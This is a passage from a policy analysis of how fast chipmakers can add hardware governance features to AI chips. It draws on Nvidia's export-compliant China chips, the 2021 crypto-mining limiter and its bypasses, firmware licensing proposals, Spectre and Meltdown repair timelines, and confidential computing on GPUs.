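Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to stay below even the lighter level. Wccftech gave its peak speed as 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance is 296 × 8 = 2,368, only 32 points below the limit of 2,400. The H20 uses the H100's 814-square-millimeter die, which gives it a performance density of 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9, below the applicable limit of 3.2. An unrestricted H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, with a density of about 19, so the H20 has 85% less peak performance.

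The rule did not limit memory or the speed of links between chips, and Nvidia cut neither in the H20. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and its memory is faster. When a trained language model generates text, memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, estimated that the H20 is more than 20% faster than the H100 at this work. The H20's specifications list the same link speed as the H100, 900 gigabytes per second, although Tom's Hardware had predicted slower links in *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market*. Under both rules, Nvidia reduced the quantity that BIS measured and kept most of the other features its customers wanted.

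A week after the rule came out, Patel and colleagues wrote in SemiAnalysis that Nvidia couldn't get around it even with an entirely new design, and that adding blank silicon to lower the performance density wouldn't help. They seem to have overlooked that BIS counts the whole area of a modern logic die, including disabled parts. When Nvidia disables arithmetic units on a large die, its performance falls but its area stays the same, so the performance density falls.

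The article about the H20 appeared on November 9, which was 16 days after that prediction and 23 days after the rule. It reported that Nvidia already had samples and would start mass production within a month. Li (2023), in *Nvidia to Tailor Three New Chips for China Market*, expected a launch as early as November 16. TrendForce then reported a delay to the end of the year, presumably because of talks with the Commerce Department. In late February 2024, Kress said Nvidia had started shipping products to China that needed no licence, according to Fortune (2024). South China Morning Post's *Tech war* described these as samples for customers, so large volumes probably came later.

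| Chip | Original | Main cut | First public sign of the chip | Time since the government acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | Links from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second | November 2022 | 10 weeks from the letter, 1 month from the rule |
| H800 | H100 | Links from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second | March 2023 | 7 months from the letter, 5 months from the rule |
| H20 | H100 | 85% of peak arithmetic | November 2023 (samples) | 3 weeks to samples, 4 months to first shipments |

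The H20 took more work than the A800. Nvidia had to disable or slow down arithmetic units and, at the packaging stage, attach different memory, but neither step needs new masks.

### Whether Nvidia had a head start

These lead times are somewhat misleading because Nvidia began some work before the rules came out. It learned of both tests from the letter of August 2022, six weeks before the public did, and TechNode (2022) cites a report from late September that Nvidia was already looking at alternatives for Chinese customers. It is therefore fairer to count the A800's lead time from the letter.

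Nvidia probably had a longer head start on the H20. Rumors of a ban on the A800 and H800 had circulated for months, and SemiAnalysis had included a ban in its sales forecasts. BIS also writes that it consulted extensively about the new limits with its technical advisory committees, which give it advice from industry. Nvidia had samples little more than three weeks after the rule appeared. Going from packaging to shipment usually takes eight weeks, so Nvidia may well have packaged the samples before the rule appeared.

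Nvidia probably didn't know the exact limits in advance, though. Patel and colleagues report that many suppliers in Taiwan expected to sell another Nvidia chip, the L40S, in China after the ban, but the new rule blocked it too. Yet the H20 is just over 1% below a limit that BIS published on October 17. My guess, which fits all the dates, is that Nvidia had the package ready and set the final performance, in fuses or firmware, once it could read the rule.

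Even if Nvidia had begun work on the H20 as soon as BIS published the first rule in October 2022, it would have needed 13 months to produce samples, less than half the time for a new architecture. But a government can't count on companies to prepare like this for every rule. Nvidia made 26% of its revenue in mainland China in its 2022 financial year, so it had a strong reason to have a replacement ready. It would have less reason to prepare a usage counter, because few customers would reward it for doing so.

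### The H20 after 2024, and the rules in December 2026

Staying below the published limits protected the H20 for about a year. In April 2025, the US government halted its sales to China by requiring a licence. Three months later, it let Nvidia resume them (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). By then, Nvidia had taken a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and for supplies it had already agreed to buy. It had made the chip only for China, and customers elsewhere could buy better ones.

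BIS had moved just as abruptly in 2023. Its October rule gave companies 30 days before most of the changes took effect, but within a week the Commerce Department told Nvidia that the limits applied to its data-center chips immediately, OODA Loop reported. In the rule, BIS defends short notice by arguing that Chinese buyers would have used a six-month delay in the 2022 controls to stockpile.

The US then loosened its controls. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a standard chip much more powerful than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the US government. A BIS rule in January 2026 allowed officials to consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The first H200s reached China in August, eight months after the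 announcement. That was twice as long as the H20's first shipments took, even though Nvidia had no engineering to do for the H200 sales. China was granting its own import licences one at a time, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the chips each buyer could purchase had to stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia's H200 sales in China lasted about three months. On November 17, 2026, Kress, then acting chief executive, said the company would stop selling the chip there, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia still had US approval for the sales, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Later that month, Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. He had long argued for selling to China, so the decision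 to stop sales may not be final.

The government had meanwhile closed another gap, which had let Chinese companies rent restricted chips they couldn't buy, using foreign data centers (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). A BIS rule from mid-November now treats such remote access as an export. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), companies have until December 21 to complete shipments already on their way and until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or cut off access. These 90 days are enough because companies only have to do paperwork and close accounts, without changing any chips.

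Congress may soon tighten the rules again. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that, according to a former White House official, the text of the annual defense bill released on December 8 would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. In 2025, Nvidia was planning the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip for China. IFP, a think tank, expected it to be far more powerful than the H20. A ban on all Blackwell chips would leave such a chip without its intended market, even if Nvidia had designed it to meet the export limits.

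### Disabling a capability and adding a function

When BIS set the new limits in October 2023, it also asked for ideas about hardware that could limit the training of large AI models, and said it could exempt chips with such hardware from the controls. Nvidia had samples of the H20 within weeks. More than a year later, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) was still recommending that the government fund research into such hardware, and warned that existing mechanisms needed much stronger protection against well-resourced attackers. However, Nvidia had a much stronger incentive to make the H20 than to develop this hardware. The H20 gave it access to a large market, while BIS had only invited proposals and had not promised anyone an exemption.

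The links between chips allow a fairer comparison, because either a cut or an added function could limit them. The A800 has four links switched off, which slows communication between chips for every customer and in every system. CNAS describes an alternative in which a chip communicates at high speed with only a certain number of other chips, and the exporter can change that number later. This would hinder large training clusters without affecting small systems. But the chip would have to recognize the chips it is connected to, accept new limits only from the exporter, and resist tampering by an owner who can open the server. To add these functions, Nvidia would have to develop and test new firmware at least, and perhaps new circuitry.

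A restriction can take as long to add as any other new function if the chip has no built-in way to impose it. Nvidia could reduce the H20's arithmetic speed by disabling or slowing existing units. It could not have used the same method to stop the chip from training models while letting it run them at full speed, because both tasks use the same units. But a manufacturer can add a function fairly quickly if firmware alone can provide it.

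Even the quick cuts applied only to chips that Nvidia had not yet sold, so an A100 that a Chinese company bought in July 2022 still has all 12 of its links.

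## The 2021 mining limiter on graphics cards

Nvidia's cuts for the Chinese market slowed a chip down for every kind of work, but its 2021 limiter on GeForce gaming cards was designed to slow them only when they mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners overcame the limiter in a little over a year. The 2024 proposal for firmware licences, which an AI chip would have to keep renewing to go on working, compares them with the limiter and argues that licences would be simpler.

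Mining cryptocurrency means repeating a calculation called a hash many millions of times a second in the hope of earning new coins. Graphics cards were good at this. Smith and Cutress (2021), in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, estimated that Nvidia's top gaming card earned about $15 a day. Professional miners were buying cards by the pallet, and gamers found empty shelves.

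### From launch to removal

Nvidia announced the limiter on February 18, 2021, in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021). The RTX 3060, a $329 card that went on sale a week later, would detect Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by about half. Nvidia launched a separate line of processors for miners on the same day, so it had a commercial reason to keep gamers and miners apart. According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, Nvidia told reporters that the limiter was "not just a driver thing". Nvidia meant that the driver, the software a computer's operating system uses to control the card, had to complete a secure handshake with the chip and the card's firmware.

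Less than three weeks after the launch, Nvidia accidentally undid the limiter by releasing a test driver, version 470.05, that let the RTX 3060 mine at full speed in some configurations. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explained that anyone with a copy could still use and share it, because the driver had no expiry date and Nvidia had signed it, so the cards accepted it as genuine. The release did less damage than it could have because the driver was for Windows and industrial miners preferred Linux.

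A later driver restored the limit, as Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported, but miners who already had the faulty driver had no reason to install it. Nvidia then changed the cards themselves, shipping revised RTX 3060s from mid-May 2021 and limited versions of the faster RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 from the end of the month. *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* (Smith, 2021) described new firmware on these cards that required a minimum driver version, so miners couldn't use older drivers that lacked the limiter.

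The revised RTX 3060 came three months after Nvidia announced the limiter and two months after the faulty driver. The card maker GALAX listed the revised chips under new model numbers, according to Notebookcheck's *NVIDIA announces 'Lite Hash Rate' anti-mining refresh* (2021). But making the wafers alone takes about three months, so Nvidia probably changed only firmware and fuses, unless it had begun the revision before the first limited card went on sale.

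The limit applied only to newly made cards, as Wuebbling confirmed in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, so cards that Nvidia had already sold were unaffected. The RTX 3080 had been on the market for eight months by then. Nvidia probably left existing cards alone because their owners could keep their existing drivers, as Smith and Cutress had explained in February.

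Miners overcame the revised limiter in stages. In August 2021, a new version of the mining program NBMiner raised limited cards from 50% to almost 70% of full speed (TechPowerUp, *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs*, 2021). On May 7, 2022, the mining-software company NiceHash said it could restore full speed (The Block, *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround*, 2022). Independent testers confirmed this, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Two cards launched in 2022 had a newer version of the limiter, but by May 19 NiceHash could run those at 90% (TechPowerUp, *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs*, 2022).

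| Limiter | Cards | On sale from | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | RTX 3060 | February 2021 | Nvidia's own driver lifted it in March 2021 |
| Revised | RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 3080 | May 2021 | Miners reached about 70% of full speed in August 2021 and 100% in May 2022 |
| Newer version | RTX 3050, RTX 3080 12 GB | 2022 | Miners reached 90% in May 2022 |

The revised limiter still reduced miners' output substantially. A miner who bought a limited card in late May 2021 and installed each workaround as soon as it appeared would have run the card at half speed for 11 weeks and at about 70% of full speed for another 38. Over those 49 weeks, the miner would have lost about 35% of the card's output.

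The limiter lost its purpose when Ethereum stopped using mining on September 15, 2022. Four weeks later, Nvidia released a driver without the limiter and left the change out of the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* describes a test on a related currency, in which the new driver raised an RTX 3080 Ti's speed from 75 million to over 103 million hashes per second.

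### Recognizing one kind of work

The limiter had to detect mining from the card's activity so that it wouldn't slow other programs. Ethereum mining was easy to detect. Smith explained that its speed depends on memory bandwidth and that almost all its memory accesses are random, which distinguishes it from games and even from other computing work. Miners couldn't change the calculation to avoid detection, because the network would have rejected their results. However, the limiter acted only on Ethereum and currencies with similar algorithms, according to ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*.

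Billy Tallis, an editor at AnandTech, described the general difficulty in a comment on the article by Smith and Cutress. A processor can easily measure whether it is running above its permitted clock speed, but it is harder to work out what a piece of software is trying to do. A strict test slows down programs that aren't mining, and a lenient one misses disguised mining software. Miners also benefited from getting only partly around the limiter, because every extra percent of speed earned them money.

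A chip that requires permission to run only has to check whether the permission is valid, without evaluating the program. Cryptography can do this check and give a yes-or-no result.

AI training is harder to recognize than mining because developers write their own code and can reorganize it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using measurements such as power draw and network traffic. But nobody had systematically tested them on users trying to disguise their training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents a newer classifier as the state of the art in robust monitoring.

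The task could be easier if inspectors had temporary access to a data center's code, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests. They could learn what its approved workloads look like from outside, and would later only have to notice departures from that pattern. The report estimates that this method would take less than two years to develop, compared with two to five years for firmware that restricts chips to approved functions, such as training on no more than 16 GPUs at once.

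Slowing a chip down is easier than working out when to do it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated an A100 with added controls on its on-chip memory. Restricting one of these memory resources to an eighth of its normal level cut performance by up to 80%, and the chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond. The controls need fewer than about 10,000 extra one-bit storage cells, which is negligible on a GPU, but they are still new circuitry. Ma, Forzani and colleagues leave it to other researchers to work out when a chip should slow down.

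### Licences that a chip must renew

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, which James Petrie wrote in 2024, avoids the recognition problem. A regulator issues each chip with licences, which are small signed files that each allow a certain number of clock cycles. After secure boot, the chip's firmware works through four steps:

1. It looks in the chip's memory for a valid licence. The licence must carry this chip's ID, a serial number higher than that of any licence the chip has used before, a sensible allowance and the regulator's signature.
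2. If it finds none, it asks for one and refuses to compute anything until it arrives.
3. If it finds one, it permanently records the serial number as used, adds the allowance to a meter and lets the chip run normally.
4. It counts the meter down as the chip works. At zero, it halts the chip and returns to the first step.

Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. At 1.8 billion cycles per second, roughly the speed of an H100, a chip would use them up in a little over six days. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long the chip has been in use. A meter this simple is enough if the aim is only to switch chips on or off.

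Petrie argues that firmware licensing is probably simpler than the mining limiter, since the firmware doesn't have to tell one workload from another. Petrie expects a prototype to take three months and a sturdier version six. In the best case, both new and already sold chips could have the firmware within a year. Chips with better protection built into the circuit could follow in two to four years and use the same licences.

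The limiter is a fair comparison for the code on the chip, but it is weak evidence about time, because Nvidia has never disclosed how long the original limiter took to develop. The revised cards came two to three months after the original limiter, which roughly fits Petrie's estimates for a company that already has the source code and the signing keys. But a licensing scheme also needs things Nvidia didn't need in 2021, including a regulator that decides on applications, a well-guarded key and a way to deliver licences to every chip.

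Besides secure boot, the design requires rollback protection, which makes the chip refuse firmware older than a stored minimum version. It also requires memory that the owner can't rewrite, to hold the chip's ID and the record of used licences. Nvidia's documentation for the H100 lists secure boot and rollback protection, and Petrie infers from the rollback protection that the H100 also has such memory.

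Nobody outside Nvidia knows how much of that memory is free. Petrie suggests that there may be only tens or hundreds of spare bits, and if each licence used up one bit, a chip could accept only that many licences. Over a service life of five years, each licence would have to last 18 days with 100 bits, or two months with 30 bits. A smuggled chip could keep working for that long after the regulator stopped renewing its licence. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a new random number to sign each time it starts. It would then need no record of old licences, but the system would be more complicated.

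Nvidia's faulty driver of March 2021 illustrates a weakness that Petrie also describes. Once a manufacturer has signed and released flawed firmware, an owner can exploit the flaw indefinitely by never installing the fix. The regulator would therefore want each chip to prove by attestation that its minimum firmware version has gone up.

### Assessments since 2024

More than two years later, nobody seems to have published a working prototype, so the three-month estimate is still untested. One likely reason is that outsiders can't build one on an H100 without Nvidia, because the firmware needs Nvidia's signature. The chip does seem to have processors that could run such firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites reports that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small programmable processors, some of which run a management system with access to everything on the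 chip.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes research on licensing for AI chips as at an early stage, and lists how to check licences across hundreds of thousands of chips as an open question. It cites a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock some functions of a processor. In April 2026, Ansari still classed hardware-enforced licensing as plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari also describes a milder version from the research organization RAND, in which an unlicensed GPU falls back to 1% of its performance.

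Most of the doubts concern security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that firmware restrictions on existing chips could be very difficult to make robust, and suggests using cameras in data centers to detect tampering. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that even the H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) nevertheless lists licensing among its options, in a version that limits what a chip can do unless someone confirms in time that they have received the certificates it sends. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adopts licensing as a way to pause AI development worldwide. Petrie has since designed off-switches built into the circuit (*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025)).

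### Gamers' cards and data-center chips

A licence on data-center chips would probably last longer than the mining limiter. Graphics cards had a huge number of anonymous owners, and any of them could download NiceHash's workaround once it existed. Most AI chips belong to large companies, which inspectors can visit. These companies also need warranties and want to buy the next generation of chips, and Petrie suggests making both conditional on installing the firmware. NiceHash advertised its workaround openly, but a company that sold one for a legally required licence would risk prosecution. An attacker would also gain nothing from a partial workaround like the one that restored 70% of mining speed, because a chip without a valid licence would not run at all.

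But these reasons apply mainly to owners who would probably obey the law anyway. Export controls are aimed at smugglers and foreign governments, who don't depend on Nvidia's warranty and won't let inspectors in. They also have far more to gain from bypassing a limit than the miners did. Smith estimated that an unlimited RTX 3060 earned about $5 a day, so the limiter cost its owner about $2.50 a day. An AI chip that can cost tens of thousands of dollars would be useless without a licence.

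Governments can also afford physical attacks on the chips. Petrie argues that such attacks may need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That argument is reasonable for a smuggler with a few servers, but weaker for a government that can train a team and buy the equipment. A firmware flaw would be worse, since an attacker could exploit it on every chip at once. Nvidia's mistake in 2021 did not depend on how many users were hostile, and a manufacturer that updates its firmware for years has many chances to make another.

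A firmware licence would therefore probably hold up better with American cloud companies than the limiter did, though it may hold up worse against a hostile government. A fair guess is that it would last for years with the companies and perhaps a year against the government. Petrie meant the firmware version to serve until better-protected chips arrived in two to four years, but against a government it might fail well before then.

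## Repairing processors in use after Spectre and Meltdown

Petrie's plan starts with firmware and moves the protection into the circuit in later chips. Intel followed the same order after it learned in 2017 that almost every processor it had sold had serious security flaws. Software repairs were ready in about seven months, and the first chips with repaired circuits came out after fifteen months. Manufacturers and customers wanted these repairs, so these times are probably close to the fastest a government could hope for.

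Spectre and Meltdown are flaws that come from speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by running instructions before it is clear whether they are needed. The processor throws away unneeded results, but traces remain in its fast memory, and a malicious program can use these traces to work out another program's passwords or encryption keys. Variants 1 and 2 are Spectre, and variant 3 is Meltdown.

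### From the private report to repaired chips

Google's Project Zero security team reported the flaws privately to Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1, 2017, according to Horn (2018), a member of the team. Intel spent June and July confirming them. *How Intel Is Moving From Software Fixes to Hardware Redesigns* (Pressman, 2018) describes a daily conference call between offices in Oregon, California, Texas and Israel, which let engineers work around the clock. Intel planned from the start to release software repairs first and then change the circuits in later chips.

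Google's Project Zero normally gives a company 90 days before it publishes a flaw. Intel (2018) told Congress that Project Zero extended the period for Spectre and Meltdown to January 9, 2018, because so many companies had to coordinate their repairs. The news leaked early, and Google published the details on January 3. A day later, Google wrote that it had already installed an operating-system repair on all the Linux servers that run its products.

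Intel had more trouble with firmware. On January 11, it reported that its updates were making some computers reboot. On January 22, it told computer makers, cloud companies and users to stop installing them, according to TechPowerUp (2018). Other companies also made mistakes, which Manion (2018) listed for the Senate in *Written Testimony of Art Manion* on behalf of CERT/CC, a center that coordinates the repair of security flaws. One Microsoft update stopped some AMD machines from starting. Another, meant to repair Meltdown on Windows 7, introduced a worse flaw that let any user take complete control of the computer.

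By early March, nine months after the private report, Intel had released working firmware for everything it had launched in the previous five years and for some older chips. In April it ended the campaign and canceled updates it had promised for several older chip families. Most of these families dated from 2007 to 2010, but one was from 2015, according to TechCentral.ie's *Intel finishes Spectre patching, some older CPUs won't receive planned updates* (2018). One reason Intel gave, quoted in AIwire's *Intel Reverses Course on Patching Older Chips for Spectre/Meltdown* (2018), was that some of the designs could not practically be repaired.

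Intel launched the first processors with repaired circuits in late August 2018. These were laptop chips code-named Whiskey Lake, which *Spectre and Meltdown in Hardware* (Cutress, 2018) describes as a respin of an existing design. Their circuits blocked Meltdown, but the chips still needed firmware and operating-system changes for Spectre variant 2. Repaired desktop chips followed in October.

The first repaired server processor, Cascade Lake, also had a circuit repair for variant 2. An Intel spokesperson said consumer chips would get this repair later because the flaws were complex, according to CRN's *Intel Hardware Fixes For Spectre, Meltdown & More* (2018). In August 2018, Intel still expected to start shipping Cascade Lake before the end of the year. *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, 2022), an MIT doctoral thesis, dates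 Cascade Lake to 2019.

| Date | Event | Time since the private report |
|---|---|---|
| June 1, 2017 | Google reports the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm | – |
| January 3, 2018 | Google publishes the flaws, with operating-system repairs already on its own servers | 7 months |
| January 22, 2018 | Intel withdraws faulty firmware | Almost 8 months |
| Early March 2018 | Working firmware covers five years of Intel products | 9 months |
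| Late August 2018 | Intel launches the first laptop chips with repaired circuits | 15 months |
| October 8, 2018 | Intel announces the first repaired desktop chips | 16 months |
| Late 2018 or 2019 | First repaired server chips | At least 18 months |

Intel also kept launching chips without the new circuits. It released another laptop family, Amber Lake, alongside Whiskey Lake, but made it from an unchanged older die. On the day it announced the repaired desktop chips, it announced a workstation processor, the Xeon W-3175X, that relied entirely on software and firmware for its fixes (Shilov, 2018, *Intel's New Core and Xeon W-3175X Processors*). If a law had required circuit repairs in every processor launched from August 2018, Intel would have had to redesign both products or drop them.

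### What software could repair, and at what cost

Software alone could deal with Meltdown. The operating system keeps its own memory out of a program's reach by switching between two sets of memory tables every time the program calls on it. Software can also protect against variant 1, but developers have to add instructions to the program itself wherever an attacker could exploit a wrong guess by the processor. Intel's new circuits did not address variant 1, and Smith (2018), in *Intel Publishes Spectre & Meltdown Hardware Plans*, did not expect any company to solve it in hardware that year.

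Fully repairing Variant 2 required new firmware. The first repair turned off some of the processor's guessing, and Google found that this slowed many applications considerably, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Explains Meltdown, Spectre Fix Impact On Cloud Services*. Google's engineers then devised Retpoline, which rewrites the risky jumps in a program so that the processor can't make dangerous guesses about where they lead. Retpoline needs only software, and Google reported a negligible effect on speed. But the operating system must also erase the processor's record of past jumps when it switches between programs, and older processors could do that only after a firmware update.

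Variants 3a and 4, two flaws that researchers disclosed later in 2018, also needed firmware updates, which Microsoft helped to distribute. The only complete repair for variant 4 is a setting that disables one of the processor's shortcuts. Behrens found that this setting slowed one purely computational program by as much as 34%. Linux normally turns the setting on only for programs that request it.

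Behrens measured how much the usual repairs slowed five Intel and three AMD processors by running Linux with the repairs switched on and off. The slowdown depended mostly on how often a program crossed a security boundary, such as the one between the program and the operating system.

| Workload | Slowdown from the default repairs |
|---|---|
| Constant calls to the operating system | Over 30% on older Intel chips, under 3% on the newest |
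| JavaScript in a web browser | About 15–25%, on old and new chips alike |
| Virtual machines, as in cloud computing | No clear slowdown; differences within about 3% |
| Pure computation | Usually within 0.5%, never more than 2% |

The first row shows how much time a circuit repair can save. On the older Intel chips, switching memory tables took about 200 clock cycles each way, more than four times as long as the instruction that calls the operating system. Newer chips don't have the Meltdown flaw, so they skip the switch. Browsers have not benefited in the same way because their slowdown comes from variants 1 and 4, and the newest chips Behrens tested were still vulnerable to both.

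These are laboratory tests, and the first two workloads are close to the worst case for the repairs. Intel expected the software repair for variant 2 to reduce performance by 3–10%, depending on the workload. Manion warned the Senate that owners of busy servers might have to buy more machines to make up for the lost performance.

Likewise, how much a firmware function slows an AI chip would probably depend on how often it interrupts the chip. Checking a licence every six days would barely slow the chip, but inspecting every piece of work that a program sends to it could slow it considerably.

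### Three clocks

Software fixes for Spectre and Meltdown took months, and new chips took more than a year. Owners were still using many of the old machines in 2022.

The seven months for software include time the companies spent waiting for an agreed publication date, so the engineering may have taken less time. Installation could be very quick where one company controlled both the machines and the software, as Google did. Other owners had to wait for several companies in turn. Intel mostly sells components, so it had to give its firmware to computer and operating-system makers, who tested it and passed it on.

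The public dates show roughly how long the silicon changes took to design and then to produce. On March 15, 2018, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that the company had redesigned parts of the processor, according to MacRumors' *Intel's 8th-Gen Xeon and Core Processors Feature Redesigned Hardware* (2018). The design work had therefore taken at most nine and a half months. Whiskey Lake came out five and a half months after his statement, which is about how long it takes to make, package and test a chip on a familiar process. Cascade Lake took longer, and Intel was still doing final tests on its silicon in August.

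The third timescale, for replacing the processors in use, is much longer. *An Interview with Lisa Spelman, VP of Intel's DCG* (Cutress, 2018) points out that a chart of server shipments Intel showed in August 2018 still included two old families, Broadwell and Haswell. Broadwell dates from 2014 and Haswell is older, so customers were buying new copies of vulnerable designs more than a year after Intel learned of the flaws. Some analysts thought companies would replace their machines early to get the repaired circuits, but Krzanich expected a negligible effect on sales.

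Four years after the disclosure, Behrens still expected processors from 2017 and earlier to stay in use for years. The thesis presents Ward, a new operating-system design that removes up to half the slowdown the repairs cause on these older chips. Ward would have had little value if most owners had already replaced them. AI chips may go out of service at a different rate.

The new chips needed further repairs too. Researchers discovered a related group of flaws, microarchitectural data sampling, that also affects Cascade Lake. To guard against it, the processor must clear some of its internal buffers whenever it returns from the operating system to a program, which takes about 460 cycles. In November 2024, Intel still listed Cascade Lake as needing both firmware and software fixes for several later flaws. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (Randal, 2023) concludes that the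 industry has largely dealt with Meltdown-type flaws, but that Spectre-type flaws have proved far harder to fix. According to Randal, the repairs in common use protect against only a small subset of the known variants.

A governance function could have the same problem. If attackers found a way around a usage counter two years after its launch, the manufacturer might be able to patch it in firmware. If not, the manufacturer would have to change the circuit again, and the slow replacement of installed chips would start over.

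### How far the comparison holds

Intel's fifteen months leave out the years already spent on the rest of the chip, so they are not the lead time of a new one. Intel had begun designing Cascade Lake before it knew how to repair the flaws, and then added the repairs. The chip has the same basic architecture, maximum number of cores and 14-nanometer manufacturing process as its predecessor, according to *Intel Offers More Specifics on Upcoming Cascade Lake Processor* (Feldman, 2018).

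Intel was also lucky with the timing. Lisa Spelman, who ran its server-processor business, told Cutress that the company had delayed handing over the Cascade Lake design, a step it calls a tape-in, until the repairs were in place. She described the delay as a "couple of weeks hit", but said that designing the repairs had certainly taken longer. Had Google's report arrived a few months later, Intel might have had to choose between a much longer delay and another generation without repairs. AnandTech's *Intel at Hot Chips 2018* (2018) noted that Intel did not give a lead time for building repairs for later flaws into its circuits.

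Adding the usage counter would depend on the same kind of luck. If Nvidia's Feynman design is still open to small additions, the 21-month wait would be close to Cascade Lake's. If the design has closed, Intel's experience gives no reason to expect the counter before the 2029 chip. Intel made its repaired chips in its own factories on a process it had used for years, while Feynman's process will be new to Nvidia.

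The companies also had an unusually strong incentive to hurry. Project Zero was going to publish the flaws whether or not the repairs were ready. Intel, AMD and Arm are competitors but cooperated on security. Cloud companies wanted the repairs because their customers share processors. Even so, Manion advised owners to think carefully before installing the updates, since people who didn't share their computers might gain little security in return for slower machines. Owners would have even less reason to want a usage counter.

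Intel's task was harder than adding a counter in two ways, though. First, Intel had to work in secret, and told only the companies that could help with the repairs. The US government's computer emergency team learned of the flaws when Google published them. A manufacturer responding to a public rule could consult all its customers and suppliers from the start. Second, Intel had to change how the processor core runs instructions speculatively, which affects the speed of almost every program, whereas a counter could be a small separate block. A willing manufacturer adding a counter might therefore save a few months of design and testing.

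## How confidential computing reached AI chips

Confidential computing reached AI chips as an ordinary product feature, without a deadline like the one Google set for Intel's Spectre and Meltdown repairs. Getting from the first published design to a rack of 72 GPUs took almost eight years. Confidential computing is the existing feature most similar to the usage counter, because both need a secret key in the chip, signed firmware and attestation.

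Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a processor has to decrypt the data to work on it, and the computer's operator can then read it. With confidential computing, the processor decrypts data only inside an area that the operator can't read or alter. The customer can verify this protection remotely before sending anything secret. An AI company could then run its model on a cloud company's servers without revealing the model.

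### From one emulated GPU to a rack

CPUs already had such protected areas when Volos, Vaswani and Bruno designed one for GPUs in *Graviton* (2018). Two of the three worked at Microsoft Research. Their design puts a secret key in the GPU's fuses and stops the driver from controlling the GPU's memory, because an attacker might have taken over the driver. The command processor, the unit that receives work from the CPU, tracks who owns each piece of memory and blocks requests that would expose it to anyone else. The design doesn't change the GPU's cores or memory controller.

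Volos and colleagues had no chip with these functions, so they emulated them on ordinary Nvidia graphics cards. They put the slowdown at 17–33%. In the emulation, training a small image-recognition network took 53% longer, mainly because software had to decrypt every command. They estimated that a decryption engine built into the chip would reduce the total increase in training time for this network to 17%.

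Nvidia's engineers first tried to provide confidential computing without new circuitry. Nvidia's GPUs already had a protected memory area that kept users from copying films, and new firmware let the A100 use a similar area for computing. Microsoft offered this feature to some Azure customers as a private preview. The feature kept data secret, but it couldn't hide the customer's code or stop an attacker from altering the code or the data.

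The H100 was the first GPU with full confidential computing, which required several new circuits, including a firewall that hides the chip's control registers from the server. Gu, Valdez and colleagues tested the firewall in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) by reading all 4.2 million register addresses of an H100. About 8% returned a value in normal operation, compared with 0.02% in confidential mode.

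The H100's circuits for confidential computing were on sale long before customers could use them. The chip reached the market in late 2022, but Nvidia's software didn't support confidential computing until July 2023, according to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*. That first release was only a preview. NAND Research's *Research Note*, from late April 2024, reports that Nvidia had just made the feature generally available, about 18 months after the first H100s shipped. Nvidia's announcement covered only one GPU at a time.

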